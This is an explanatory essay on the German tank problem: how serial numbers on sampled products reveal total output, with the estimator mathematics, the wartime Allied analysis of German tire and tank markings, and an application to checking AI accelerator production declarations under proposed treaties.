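# Serial-number estimation of enemy production and its application to AI chips

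## How numbers on sampled products can reveal total output

Serial-number analysis uses the numbers and codes on a sample of a manufacturer's products to estimate how many it has made. It works because factories commonly number their goods in order. If the first item is numbered 1 and the hundredth is numbered 100, the numbers on a handful of items found anywhere give a rough idea of how many have been made.

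A visitor to a town sees five taxis, with the license numbers 14, 37, 52, 71 and 88. If the town numbers its taxis from 1, it has licensed at least 88. It has almost certainly not licensed 5,000, because five taxis picked at random from 5,000 would hardly ever all have numbers below 100. The numbers seen are about eighteen apart on average, so the highest number in the town is probably about eighteen above 88, and a fair guess for the total is a little over a hundred. Statisticians have turned this reasoning into an exact formula, and they call the puzzle the German tank problem after its best-known use. Stratigery's *Practical Techniques in Serial Number Analysis* recounts that the statistician Leo Goodman illustrated it with thirty-one numbers from the bookshelves and desks of his department at the University of Chicago.

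The problem takes its name from work that began in early 1943, when the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London started studying the markings on captured German equipment to learn how much Germany was producing, and in which factories. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) explains why the existing estimates were poor. Some analysts had projected prewar German figures forward using British or American experience. Others had estimated which units the German army had in the field and calculated production from those units' standard equipment. Secret sources and interrogations produced so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for any output figure at any given factory, and so chose whatever already seemed reasonable.

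The markings were better evidence because they were useful to the Germans themselves. A number on a tire or a tank helped the maker trace a faulty item to its source and helped the army keep its spare parts in order. A firm that dropped its numbers to frustrate the enemy would have lost both benefits. Most of the estimates from markings agreed well with the official German production statistics that became available after the war.

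For accelerators, the processors that companies buy in very large numbers to train and run AI systems, outsiders often already have a figure and want to know whether it is true. The figure may be a company's claim about its sales or, under international agreements that some researchers have proposed, a production declaration, which is a producer's or a state's own statement of how many chips it has made. This is a narrower question than the one the Allies faced in 1943, when they had no German figure to test and had to produce their own estimate.

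### What there is to count

Anyone checking a count of chips first has to define what one chip is, which is less obvious than it sounds because of how chips are made.

Production starts with a wafer, a silicon disc that measures twelve inches across for advanced processors. A chip factory, or fab, prints many copies of the same circuit on each wafer and processes the wafers in batches, or lots, commonly of up to 25. Each wafer is then cut into dies, pieces of silicon that each hold one copy of the circuit. Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes estimates of AI chip production, estimates that one wafer provides dozens of usable accelerator dies. The exact number depends on the size of the die and on the yield, which is the share of dies that work.

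A working die must be packaged before it can go into a product. In an AI accelerator, the logic die does the calculating and needs data very quickly, so it sits beside high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory dies. In the packaging step, the manufacturer mounts logic dies and memory stacks on an interposer, usually another piece of silicon, with dense copper wiring that carries data between them. The result is the package, which most people would recognize as the chip. Fabs cannot print a single logic die much larger than about 850 square millimeters, so designers who want more computing power put several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of memory, according to Epoch AI. The package then goes onto a circuit board, as a module or a card, and the boards go into servers. One common Nvidia server holds eight accelerators,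 and the company's NVL72 rack holds 72.

The count changes at each of these stages. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell processors, he was counting the two dies in each package separately, so Epoch AI puts the number at three million. A die count also overstates the number of finished accelerators when some packages fail. Huawei's Ascend 910C also combines two dies, and Shilov's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites industry sources who told the think tank CSIS that roughly 75% of 910Cs survived packaging at the time. At that rate, 100 good dies would make 50 packages, of which 37 or 38 would work.

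The number of chips made can also differ from the number sold. Cambricon, a Chinese designer, reported that it produced 127,673 units in 2025 across all its product lines and sold 117,436. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 of its H200 accelerators in stock at the end of that year. Even without a stockpile, the stages of production are weeks apart. Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer is complete about ten weeks (range eight to fourteen) before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before shipment. A date code, which marks the week, month or year of manufacture or packaging, therefore gives the time of only one stage, and the timing of the others has to be inferred.

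### Why an outsider would want a separate estimate

Most companies do not publish exactly how many accelerators they sell. Epoch AI, which tracks six designers, has to estimate the numbers from revenue and likely prices, or by combining press reports with other analysts' estimates. These estimates can be far off. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated the total number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, but Amazon then disclosed a figure of 1.4 million.

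Huawei's output is harder to estimate because nobody has a comparable disclosure to correct the estimates. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department 200,000. Epoch AI suspects that the lowest figure covers only chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain, so part of the fourfold gap may come from different definitions. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates a median of 1.5 million chips using a model of Huawei's memory supply, and it notes that the Wall Street Journal gives the same number. The newspaper was reporting what Huawei itself expected to ship, so the match is weaker support than an independent estimate would be.

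Better estimates of chip production would satisfy commercial curiosity, but they matter more for proposals to limit dangerous AI development by treaty, which mostly work by controlling the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined eight such proposals, six of which include some kind of production tracking. Under the general scheme it describes, states would declare most existing chips when they join, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would give each party 120 days to hand over a register of its AI chip clusters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have chipmakers report their production volumes to a global registry, and inspectors would compare the entries with factory logs, customs papers and large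 buyers' purchase records.

Declarations alone are not enough for this purpose. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that some parties may see a strategic advantage in breaking such an agreement, so the others need a way to check that does not rely on goodwill. The total matters most, because inspectors can only find out how many chips are missing by subtracting the chips they have located from the chips that exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. If the true total were a million higher, another million chips could sit in unlisted buildings and the subtraction would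 not reveal them. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden capacity as the computing power needed for a violation falls, since a small data center looks much like any other building.

Very few firms can make AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes it feasible to monitor production directly. Where inspectors have access to every fab and packaging plant, serial numbers would add little to what they know about new chips. But that access depends on the consent of the inspected state, and it comes too late for chips that left the factory before the agreement began. Factory records can also mislead. Shilov relates a report that Huawei obtained about two million Ascend dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies, in which case TSMC's order books would have listed the wrong customer.

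A sample of finished chips gives evidence from the far end of the supply chain. This evidence is not wholly independent of the producer, because an analyst who disregards the producer's claims about its output still has to rely on how the producer numbers its chips.

### The four conditions

A few serial numbers can be used to estimate total output only if the numbers follow production, the analyst can identify the series, the sample is representative, and the producer is not hiding output.

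Many product numbers do not follow the order of production. If a bakery hands out numbered tickets in order, the eighty-third customer of the day gets ticket 83, and anyone who finds that ticket on the floor learns that at least 83 customers have come. If the staff tore tickets from the roll at random, the number would not show how many customers had come. When products also carry dates, analysts can often check whether the numbers follow production, because later dates should go with higher numbers. Most German tire makers' numbers passed this test once analysts had worked out which letters stood for which months.

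An analyst has to identify which numbers belong to the same series, meaning one run of numbers that a maker assigns in order, for example to one model or at one factory. A band is a block within a series that belongs to one maker or model. The floors of a hotel are like bands with most of their numbers unused. Room 412 is on the fourth floor, which may have only fifteen rooms, so someone who overlooks the gaps in the numbering will estimate far too many rooms. Someone who does not know that the hotel has an annex with its own room 412 will estimate too few. Ruggles and Brodie describe such gaps in the numbering of German tanks, whose makers received bands of numbers and did not always fill them. With AI accelerators, an analyst would have to learn whether a company numbers each model or factory separately, and whether a given mark counts dies, packages or boards.

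Even when analysts fully understand a numbering system, their estimate can be wrong because of sampling bias, a difference between the items they obtain and the items the producer made. If a marathon gives its lowest numbers to the fastest runners, a spectator who leaves after watching the finish for half an hour will see only low numbers and underestimate the size of the race. More observations of this kind would not correct the error, because other spectators who left then would have seen the same runners. The tires collected during the war included far too many from aircraft, because many came off planes shot down over Britain, so the analysts had to treat aircraft and truck tires separately. An outside laboratory would probably get its AI accelerators from resellers, seized shipments or broken servers. There is little reason to expect these to represent total output, since most accelerators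 go straight into the data centers of large buyers.

Concealment is a different kind of problem, because the sample may contain no sign of it. Suppose a restaurant owner evades tax by keeping two receipt books and entering only one in his accounts. A tax inspector who collects receipts from the first book will find that they run in order and will estimate that book's length correctly, but she will be wrong about the restaurant's income. She will find out only if she gets a receipt from the second book, perhaps with a number she already has. German firms did conceal some information. Tire makers coded their dates so that retail customers could not tell how old a tire was, and after 1940 tank makers replaced their names with three-letter codes for security. But they kept numbering their products in ways that Allied analysts could follow. A chipmaker bound by a production declaration would know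 in advance that others meant to collect its serial numbers, and it could change how it assigns them before anyone took the first sample.

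## The mathematics of estimating a total from a numbered sample

When all four conditions hold, estimating the total has an exact solution. A maker numbers its products from 1 to N without skipping a number. An analyst who does not know N obtains k of these products, and each product was equally likely to be obtained. The highest serial number among the k is the sample maximum, m. The textbook German tank problem is to estimate N from the k serial numbers.

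Leo Goodman worked out the theory in *Serial Number Analysis* (1952). According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Leo A. Goodman* (2024), he started from the wartime work that Ruggles and Brodie had described. He added a best estimate of the total, a measure of its error, and a version for series whose first number is unknown. His second paper, from 1954, dealt with practical use.

### The highest number plus the average gap

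The usual classroom example is a sample of four tanks with the serial numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60. As with the taxis, the total is probably somewhat above the highest number seen, and the problem is to estimate by how much.

One approach is to double the sample average and subtract one, because the numbers from 1 to N have an average of (N + 1)/2. The four numbers average 40.25, which gives an estimate of 79.5. Caminati (2023), in *Serial number analysis*, points out that the estimate can be lower than the highest number seen. For the numbers 2, 3 and 40, this method gives a total of 29, although the total must be at least 40.

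A better approach, as with the taxis, is to add the average gap to the sample maximum. Eighteen unseen numbers lie below 19, twenty between 19 and 40, one between 40 and 42, and seventeen between 42 and 60. That makes 56 unseen numbers in four gaps, or 14 per gap on average. Because the sample is random, the analyst has no reason to expect the gap from 60 up to the last tank made to be longer or shorter than the others. The best guess for its length is therefore 14, and the estimate is 60 + 14 = 74.

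In general, k numbers with the maximum m leave m − k unseen numbers in k gaps, so the average gap is m/k − 1. Adding this to m gives the standard formula, in which the hat marks an estimate of N:

N̂ = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

The same formula follows from the probabilities, as Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021) show in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*. Write C(N, k) for the number of different samples of k items that an analyst could draw from N. If the highest number is m, the other k − 1 numbers must come from the m − 1 numbers below it, and there are C(m − 1, k − 1) ways to choose them. The probability that the highest number is m is therefore

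P(m) = C(m − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)

for every m from k to N. Multiplying each m by its probability and adding up the results gives the average maximum over all possible samples. The sum simplifies because m × C(m − 1, k − 1) equals k × C(m, k), and because the values of C(m, k) for all m from k to N add up to C(N + 1, k + 1). After cancellation,

average of m = k(N + 1)/(k + 1)

So with four items, the maximum is on average four-fifths of N + 1. Replacing that average with the observed m and solving for N gives the standard formula again.

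Suppose a maker has produced five items, numbered 1 to 5, and the analyst obtains two. Of the ten possible pairs, one has a maximum of 2, two have a maximum of 3, three have 4 and four have 5. The formula turns these maxima into estimates of 2, 3.5, 5 and 6.5. Only three of the ten pairs give the correct total, but the average over all ten is exactly 5. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, meaning that its overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average.

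The doubled average is also unbiased, but it uses the lower numbers, which contain no further information about N once the analyst has the highest one. If the maximum is 60, the other three numbers are a random draw from 1 to 59, whether the factory made 60 tanks or 6,000. O'Neill (2022) proves this in *The Distribution of Order Statistics Under Sampling Without Replacement*, and a standard theorem then implies that no other unbiased estimate varies less from sample to sample than the one based on the maximum.

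No other formula that uses only m is unbiased. Caminati, following Goodman, shows that unbiasedness fixes the estimate for each possible maximum in turn. With samples of four, a total of 4 always produces the maximum 4, so the estimate for m = 4 must be 4. If the total is 5, one sample in five has the maximum 4 and the rest have the maximum 5, so the estimates average 5 only if the estimate for m = 5 is 5.25. The estimates for m = 6 and above follow in the same way.

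Lee and Miller (2022), in *Generalizing the German Tank Problem*, tried to improve on the original formula by using the second-highest number or weighted combinations of several numbers, but all of these did worse. By O'Neill's formulas, an estimate that uses only the second-highest of four numbers has more than 2.5 times the variance of one that uses the highest.

### How large the error is

The variance of the estimate is

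(N + 1)(N − k) / (k(k + 2))

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth. When N is much larger than k, the standard deviation is close to N divided by the square root of k(k + 2), so the relative error is roughly 1/k, or slightly less. For the four tanks, using 74 for the unknown N gives a standard deviation of about 15.

The percentage error hardly depends on how many items exist, so twenty random serial numbers are about as informative for a product with a run of ten million as for one with a run of ten thousand. The error also shrinks unusually fast as the sample grows. Quadrupling the number of serial numbers cuts the error to about a quarter, whereas quadrupling the number of respondents in an opinion poll only halves it. This is another advantage over the doubled average, whose error shrinks only as fast as a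 poll's. With 25 numbers, the doubled average has three times the standard deviation of the standard estimate.

The total N cannot be below m but could be far above it, so a one-sided range describes the uncertainty better than a plus-or-minus figure. In a sample of five, the chance that every item comes from the first 55% of the series is 0.55^5, or about 0.05. The highest number, m, is therefore above 55% of N in about 95% of samples, and in those samples N is less than m/0.55, or about 1.82m. For a sample of k items, the 95% range runs from m to m / 0.05^(1/k).

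| Numbers in the sample (k) | Estimate of N, for large m | Typical relative error | 95% range for N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2m | 58% | m to 20m |
| 2 | 1.5m | 35% | m to 4.5m |
| 5 | 1.2m | 17% | m to 1.82m |
| 10 | 1.1m | 9% | m to 1.35m |
| 20 | 1.05m | 5% | m to 1.16m |

For the four tanks, this rule gives a range from 60 to 127. The range is slightly too wide because the rule allows for drawing the same tank twice. Goodman's exact version, which Höhle and Held (2006) restate in *Bayesian Estimation of the Size of a Population*, gives an upper limit of 125.

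All of this assumes that k counts independent finds. France (2026), in *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent*, applies the formula to a robot that searches for the source of a smell, and warns that a slow sensor can report the same puff of odor several times, which makes the robot's k too large and its range too narrow. Physical products can cause the same problem. The eight accelerators in one server might have neighboring numbers if they left the factory together, and an analyst would then learn little more from all eight than from one. If a sample of twenty numbers really amounts to two independent finds, the table's last row would give an upper limit of 1.16m for N when the evidence only supports a limit of 4.5m. An item found twice should also count only once, although repeats are useful in capture-recapture, a different method that estimates a total from how often the same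 individuals appear in two samples.

### Combining the sample with other knowledge

The calculation so far has used only the sample. Analysts usually know something else about a factory, such as its size or its supply of steel, and they can include this knowledge using Bayesian statistics. They first assign each possible total a prior, which is its probability based on what they knew before seeing the sample. They then calculate the likelihood, which is the probability of obtaining the observed sample if that total were true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each total, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each total given both the sample and the earlier knowledge.

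If the total is N, every sample of k numbers is equally likely, so each has probability 1/C(N, k). The likelihood is zero if N is smaller than m, the largest number in the sample. The four tank numbers are about 130 times as likely with a total of 60 as with a total of 200.

Höhle and Held work out the posterior for a flat prior, which treats every total as equally plausible beforehand:

P(N given m) = ((k − 1)/m) × C(m, k)/C(N, k), for N of m or more

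This probability is highest for a total of m and falls steadily for larger totals. For the four tanks, it is 5% for a total of exactly 60, about 2% for 74 and 0.6% for 100.

The distribution has a long tail of high totals, which makes its mean higher than its median. The mean is (m − 1)(k − 1)/(k − 2), which for the four tanks is 59 × 3/2 = 88.5. The median, the point with half of the probability on each side, falls between 74 and 75, close to the standard estimate. The posterior probability is 20% that there are more than 100 tanks and 2.5% that there are more than 200. A total of 300 affects the median no more than a total of 80 does, since both are above the halfway point, but it counts toward the mean in proportion to its size. With a sample of two numbers the mean is infinite, and with one number the flat prior gives no usable posterior, because the probabilities cannot be scaled to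 add up to one.

A flat prior over all whole numbers is also an unrealistic description of what anyone believes about a factory, since it treats a billion tanks as no less plausible than a hundred. Suppose the analysts learn from the factory's steel deliveries that it cannot have made more than 100 tanks. With a prior that is flat up to 100 and zero above it, the same four numbers give a posterior mean of 73 and a median of 70. Outside knowledge makes the most difference at the upper end because the sample already sets a firm lower limit on the total but only a loose upper one.

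*A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) tests how much the upper limit set on the total affects the estimate. In its example, three tanks numbered 3, 14 and 15 are sampled from a true total of 20. With a limit of 35, the median is 19, and the most probable totals that together reach 80% probability run from 15 to 25. Raising the limit to 70 moves the median only to 20, but the top of the range rises to 29. With nine more tanks in the sample, the range covers only 19 and 20.

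The prior loses influence as the sample grows. Höhle and Held illustrate this with the Munster Bank, an Irish bank that collapsed in 1885. Historians wanted to know how many customers it had, and the evidence that survived for its head office in Cork was a list of 48 account numbers, the highest being 1,812. With a flat prior, the posterior mean for the number of accounts is about 1,850. Höhle and Held then imagine that a former employee remembered a figure of around 2,000 and build a prior around it, which raises the mean by less than two accounts.

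A confident prior can also do harm. If the factory in the steel example had made 150 tanks, the limit of 100 would give the true total a probability of zero, and no amount of data could raise it. The analysts would discover their mistake only when they found a tank numbered above 100.

### When the first number is unknown

Makers do not always start at 1. A series might begin at 1,001 or at 50,000, and the analyst may not know where. Goodman's solution uses the difference between the highest and lowest numbers in the sample:

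N̂ = (max − min)(k + 1)/(k − 1) − 1

The reasoning about gaps still applies, but now there are unseen numbers at both ends. The four tank numbers have 38 unseen numbers between them, in three gaps that average 12.7. Adding one such gap below 19 and another above 60 gives a total of about 67, instead of 74. Clark and colleagues derived the same formula in 2021 and wrote that they had not found it in print, but Goodman's 1952 paper contains it.

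Not knowing the start makes the typical error a little over 40% larger for samples of a few dozen, but the formula can be used to estimate the output of a particular period. Suppose a maker has produced 1,000 items by the end of June and 1,100 by the end of July. If the items have date codes, an analyst can take twenty made in July and treat them as a series with an unknown start, which gives an estimate of July's output with a typical error of about 6. Estimating the June and July totals from twenty random serial numbers each and subtracting gives an error of about 70 on a true difference of 100, because each total has an error of about 50.

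The 31 numbers that Goodman collected from his department's furniture ran from 83 to 2,787, which gives an estimate of 2,883 pieces. Höhle and Held recount that his secretary then tracked down the university's records, and the true figure was 2,885. The close match was partly luck, since the typical error for a sample of this size is about 130 pieces.

The same arithmetic works for anything numbered in order, and the wartime analysts even used tire mold numbers.

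### Testing whether the numbers are evenly spread

The lower numbers can show whether the estimate's assumptions are reasonable, although they do not improve the estimate itself. In a random sample from an unbroken series, the numbers should be spread fairly evenly over the range. If most of them cluster at one end, either the sample is not random or the maker did not use all the numbers.

Goodman checked this in his 1954 paper with a test based on the work of the mathematician Kolmogorov. He set aside the lowest and highest of his furniture numbers, which mark the ends of the range, and tested the other 29. If they were spread perfectly evenly, about 30% of them would fall in the first 30% of the range. The test measures the largest difference between the actual share and the expected one at any point in the range. For the furniture, this difference was 0.16, just below number 895, where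 only four of the 29 numbers (14%) had appeared about 30% of the way along the range. More than 31% of random samples would differ by at least that much, so Goodman had no reason to reject his sample. He would have rejected it if the difference had reached 8/29, or about 0.28, which happens in fewer than 2% of random samples.

A small sample can pass Goodman's test even when it is skewed enough to make the estimate badly wrong. Stratigery simulated 100 samples of 31 numbers clustered around 500, in a series that actually ran to 2,885. The estimates averaged about 1,530, roughly half the true total, yet only 33 of the samples failed the test.

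### What happens when an assumption fails

Unused numbers, like the missing rooms in the hotel, make the estimate too high. Suppose a maker receives three bands of a hundred numbers and uses only the first sixty in each, much as O'Neill describes for German tanks. It makes 180 items, numbered 1 to 60, 101 to 160 and 201 to 260. An analyst finds 17, 48, 109, 135, 222 and 251. Treating them as one unbroken run gives an estimate of 292, which is over 60% too high. An analyst who knows about the bands can estimate each one separately. In the first band, 17 and 48 give an estimate of 71. The finds in the second band are its 9th and 35th numbers, which give 51.5, and those in the third are its 22nd and 51st, which give 75.5. The sum is 198, which is much closer to 180.

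Overlooking a second series makes the estimate too low. Suppose one factory has made 300 items and another 200, both numbering from 1. The analyst has serial numbers 40, 130, 215 and 270 from the first factory and 25, 90 and 160 from the second, but believes all seven belong to the same series. The estimate is 308, and even the upper end of the 95% range, 414, is well below the true total of 500. Estimating the factories separately gives 337 and 212, or 549 together. A larger sample would probably include two different items with the same number, which would reveal the mistake.

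The opposite mistake is to treat a shared series as if it belonged to one model. If a maker numbers two models in a single run of 1,000, and only 200 of the items are the model of interest, the numbers on that model will still go up to nearly 1,000, and the estimate for it will be about five times too high. The analyst would need a random sample of both models to estimate the whole run and then the model's share of it.

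The effect of non-random sampling depends on which items are missing. If new items are overrepresented, the sample maximum m will be close to N, and since the formula adds only m/k − 1 to it, the estimate can be too high by at most that amount. If new items are underrepresented, there is no such limit on how far the estimate can fall below N. Simon gives the hypothetical example of an army that sends its older tanks, with the lower numbers, to the fronts that opened first. If the defenses there are strong and the enemy captures few tanks, the sample will contain too many new ones. If tanks are easy to capture there, the sample will contain too few new ones, and the estimate could be far too low.

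Suppose a maker has produced 1,000 items, but only the first 600 are where the analyst can find them. A typical sample of ten would have a maximum of about 546 and give an estimate of 600, with a 95% range from 546 to 737. The numbers would be spread evenly between 1 and 600, so Goodman's test would not detect the problem. With a hundred numbers, the maximum would typically be about 595 and the estimate would still be 600, but the range would narrow to 595 to 613. As with the marathon spectators, more observations of the same kind make the analyst more confident without bringing the estimate any closer to 1,000. Learning about the other 400 items would take a different source of samples, or some knowledge of where the maker's newest products go.

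## How wartime analysts read German markings

The economists who began studying captured equipment at the American embassy in London in early 1943 did not know how German firms numbered their goods. Most of their work was working out the numbering systems, and the arithmetic that followed was often simple.

Their office, the Economic Warfare Division, consisted of analysts on loan from the State Department, the Foreign Economic Administration and the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency. It worked closely with the British Ministry of Economic Warfare, whose rubber experts had collected the markings of about 2,000 German tires. The British had used them mainly to find out which firms made tires. They had also begun to ask whether they could estimate output from the numbers, but they were short of people and had more urgent work, so they let a few Americans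 take over the sample. OSS was already interested in the subject. Guglielmo (2008), in *The Contribution of Economists to Military Intelligence During World War II*, cites an OSS study, "Captured German Tires," dated 9 December 1942.

The people who chose targets for Allied bombers had the most use for the results. Rostow's *Waging Economic Warfare From London* describes one such group, the Enemy Objectives Unit, in which he served. The unit was formally part of the same division, and most of its members were economists. Before they recommended an industry as a target, they asked how much an attack would reduce its output, how soon German troops at the front would notice, and how long stocks of finished goods could cover the loss. To answer these questions about tires or tanks, they needed to know how many the Germans made, in which factories, and how long the goods took to reach the army.

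Biographers usually credit the method to Richard Ruggles, who completed his doctorate in economics at Harvard in 1942. Survey of Current Business' *Top Influencers* (2021) says he worked it out from the numbers on captured tanks, while an online biography, *Richard Ruggles*, says he used photographs of destroyed ones. His own article with Henry Brodie describes more of a group effort, which began with the British tire collection and took most of its first tank numbers from captured papers. Guglielmo cites a letter that Sidney Alexander, another Harvard economist, wrote on 26 May 1945 under the title "Story of the Serial Numbers Analysis". Alexander was a director of research at OSS, according to Wikipedia's *Sidney S. Alexander*, so Ruggles probably shares the credit with others.

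### The date codes on tires

Each German tire carried the maker's name in plain writing, a serial number, and two letters that stood for the date of manufacture. The analysts assumed that one letter stood for the month and the other for the year. A month code needs up to twelve different letters, while a year code for recent tires would probably need between three and six, so the position with more different letters had to be the month.

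The serial numbers helped to put the months in order. If a firm numbered its tires in one rising series, an analyst could take all of its tires with the same year letter, sort them by number, and read off the month letters from January to December. When the sample contained too few tires from a firm for this, the analysts looked for words, because some manufacturers had chosen keys that their own staff could easily remember. Ruggles and Brodie give four examples:

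| Manufacturer | Letters for January to December | Origin of the key |
|---|---|---|
| Dunlop | T I E B R A P O L N U D | "Dunlop Arbeit" (Dunlop work) spelled backwards |
| Fulda | F U L D A M U N S T E R | Name of the firm and the town of its head office |
| Phoenix | F O N I X H A M B U R G | Name of the firm and the city of its head office |
| Semperit | A B C D E F G H I J K L | The alphabet |

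Fulda's key uses the letter U for both February and July, so an analyst who found a U on a Fulda tire would have needed the serial number to tell the month.

Continental, the largest German tire company, was a harder case. The twelve letters it used for the months could be arranged to spell Braunschweig, where the company had its central offices, but when the analysts sorted the tires by serial number, the letters came out in a scrambled order. It seemed unlikely that Continental had scrambled the word on purpose, since dealers would then have needed a code book to tell a tire's age. The alternative was that the letters ran in their normal order, forward or backward, and that Continental gave each month its own band of serial numbers without keeping the bands in order, so that March's tires might have higher numbers than April's.

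If Continental had numbered each month's tires in a separate band, it would seldom have filled a band exactly, so the gap between the last tire found from one month and the first from the next would tend to be wider than the gap between two tires from the same month. Once the analysts had collected enough Continental tires, they compared the standard deviations of the two sets of gaps and found that the gaps between months varied no more than those within them. Continental had therefore numbered its tires in a single continuous series, and the scrambled word was the real code.

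The analysts had to decode the year letters in other ways. They knew that some tire sizes, especially for aircraft, were new. Other tires seemed to be the original ones on equipment that was itself dated. For some firms, 1939 stood out because production dropped sharply when the factories converted to military types. Once the analysts had reliable dates for one manufacturer, they could often work out another firm's year letters by comparing how the two firms' tires were distributed in the sample.

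### From dated tires to monthly output

The analysts could combine dates and serial numbers to estimate how many tires a firm had made in a given month. Five manufacturers produced more than 70% of German tires, and the sample contained about 1,400 of their tires. From these, the analysts estimated each firm's output for nearly every month from 1939 to mid-1943.

This works out to only about five tires per firm per month. A firm's last June number could lie anywhere between the highest June number in the sample and the lowest July number, so with five random finds a month, a typical monthly estimate is off by about a fifth. But any tires that the analyst wrongly assigns to June are missing from July, so the errors largely cancel when the months are added up. For a whole year, only the uncertainty at the two ends remains, so the typical error is under 2%.

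Two more manufacturers, which made 10% of Germany's tires, had enough tires in the sample for the analysts to estimate their production in scattered months of 1941 and 1942. The last four made 20%, and for them the analysts could only assume that each firm's share of the sample was about the same as its share of production.

The analysts had to separate aircraft tires from truck tires because aircraft tires made up almost 60% of the sample but, according to the serial numbers, only 15% of German production. An aircraft tire was therefore more than eight times as likely as a truck tire to be collected. Only three firms made aircraft tires, so counting all tires together would have greatly overstated those firms' share of production. After the analysts separated the two kinds, each major firm's share of the sample matched its share of production as calculated from serial numbers. This was a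 useful check because collecting more of a firm's tires would raise its share of the sample but not its serial numbers.

The analysts also considered whether particular factories supplied particular fronts, which would have distorted a sample that came largely from North Africa. They thought this unlikely because the sample included tires from every German tire plant they knew of, and many of the German units in Africa had come from Russia and brought their equipment with them.

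The first tire report appeared in October 1943, based on about 0.3% of the tires the Germans had made. The estimate for a month with many sampled tires barely changed when the analysts recalculated it from a random subset of them, which Ruggles and Brodie mention as another reason to trust the report. While they were preparing it, Allied bombers hit one of the factories, and the analysts could compare its monthly output before and after the raid. By July 1944 they had markings from more than 11,000 tires, enough for monthly estimates covering 98% of the industry.

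Tire manufacturers also cut a number into each mold, which left raised digits on every tire it made. They usually numbered the molds for each tire size from 1, so analysts could estimate how many molds a firm had for each size. The analysts multiplied this by the number of tires a mold could make in a day, which they learned from British manufacturers, to estimate the firm's daily capacity. Other marks showed how much of the rubber was natural, which helped analysts estimate how Germany was using its rubber stocks.

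### Unused numbers on tanks

The success with tires led the Americans to try tanks. They collected about 1,200 chassis numbers, mostly from documents. The Germans had lost tank log books in North Africa, and each book gave the tank's chassis and engine numbers, date of manufacture and assembler. Lists from divisional headquarters and repair depots contained many more numbers, and the German army's spare-parts books showed which ranges of chassis numbers belonged to which model. Allied officers also inspected captured tanks, but the documents let the analysts count tanks that no Allied soldier had seen.

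The Germans numbered their tanks by type, whichever firm built them. Mark I tanks had numbers below 20,000, Mark II tanks from 20,000 to 30,000, and so on. Within each series, some central authority had allotted one or more bands to each manufacturer. The analysts also noticed that two models of the same type never shared a block of one hundred numbers. This made it easier to order spare parts, because a model could be listed in a catalogue by a range of round numbers. When a firm changed models partway through a block, it moved to the next block and left the remaining numbers unused. The Germans changed their designs often, so the series contained many gaps.

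To find out how many numbers were missing, the analysts looked at the last two digits. If manufacturers had used every number, about a quarter of the sample would have fallen in each quarter of the blocks. In fact the higher numbers were scarcer:

| Position in the block of 100 | Mark I | Mark II | Mark III | Mark IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00–25 | 37% | 42% | 30% | 29% |
| 26–50 | 28% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
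| 51–75 | 17% | 15% | 23% | 30% |
| 76–100 | 18% | 10% | 20% | 11% |

These shares can be used to estimate how many tanks were built, if we assume that the manufacturers used every number in the first quarter of each block they started. For the Mark II, the first quarter contains 42% of the sample, so full blocks would have contained four times as much, or 168% of the actual sample. The manufacturers therefore used about 60% of the numbers (100/168). The same calculation gives 83% for the Mark III. An analyst who ignored the gaps would have counted about two-thirds too many Mark II tanks.

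The table also gives some evidence that the sample is representative. A firm that works upward through each block cannot fill more of the last quarter than of the first, so in a representative sample the shares should stay level or fall from one quarter to the next, apart from small random differences. The shares for all four types follow this pattern. As a separate check on the tank totals, the analysts estimated engine production from the engines' own serial numbers. They also found that two firms made all the engines.

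The first tank report concluded that Germany had built at most 14,000 tanks, when the accepted Allied estimate was about 40,000. Stratigery's blog post *Economic Intelligence* suggests that the serial numbers may have been partly a cover story for Ultra, the Allied intelligence from decrypted German messages, which was still secret when Ruggles and Brodie published in 1947. The post offers no evidence for this, and the gap between the two estimates makes it less likely. If decrypted messages had contained exact tank totals, Allied intelligence would hardly have accepted a figure nearly three times as high as the one from the serial numbers.

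### Gearboxes and other components

The analysts found that gearbox numbers from captured tanks were easier to work with than chassis numbers. The Germans numbered the gearboxes for each type of tank in one or two unbroken series, so there were no gaps to estimate.

When a series has no gaps, a single recent find is very useful, provided that its date is known. If gearbox 3,000 dates from June, the factory had made about 3,000 by June, and if gearbox 4,500 dates from November, it made about 1,500 over the next five months. To estimate tank output, the analysts then had to subtract the gearboxes kept as spares. One or two fairly new tanks could update the estimate just as well as a large sample of new chassis numbers, and by January 1945 the analysts knew how many Mark V (Panther) tanks the Germans had made in November 1944. They could rely on so few tanks only because larger samples had already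 shown them how the Germans numbered gearboxes.

Tank guns, radiators, turret motors and wheels each had their own number series. This changed how the Allies collected markings, because field teams had been copying useless marks and missing valuable ones. The analysts drew up forms with space for forty to fifty groups of markings on each type of equipment, and sent them out with manuals containing photographs of each mark. In London they plotted the new numbers as they arrived, to notice at once when one contradicted an earlier estimate.

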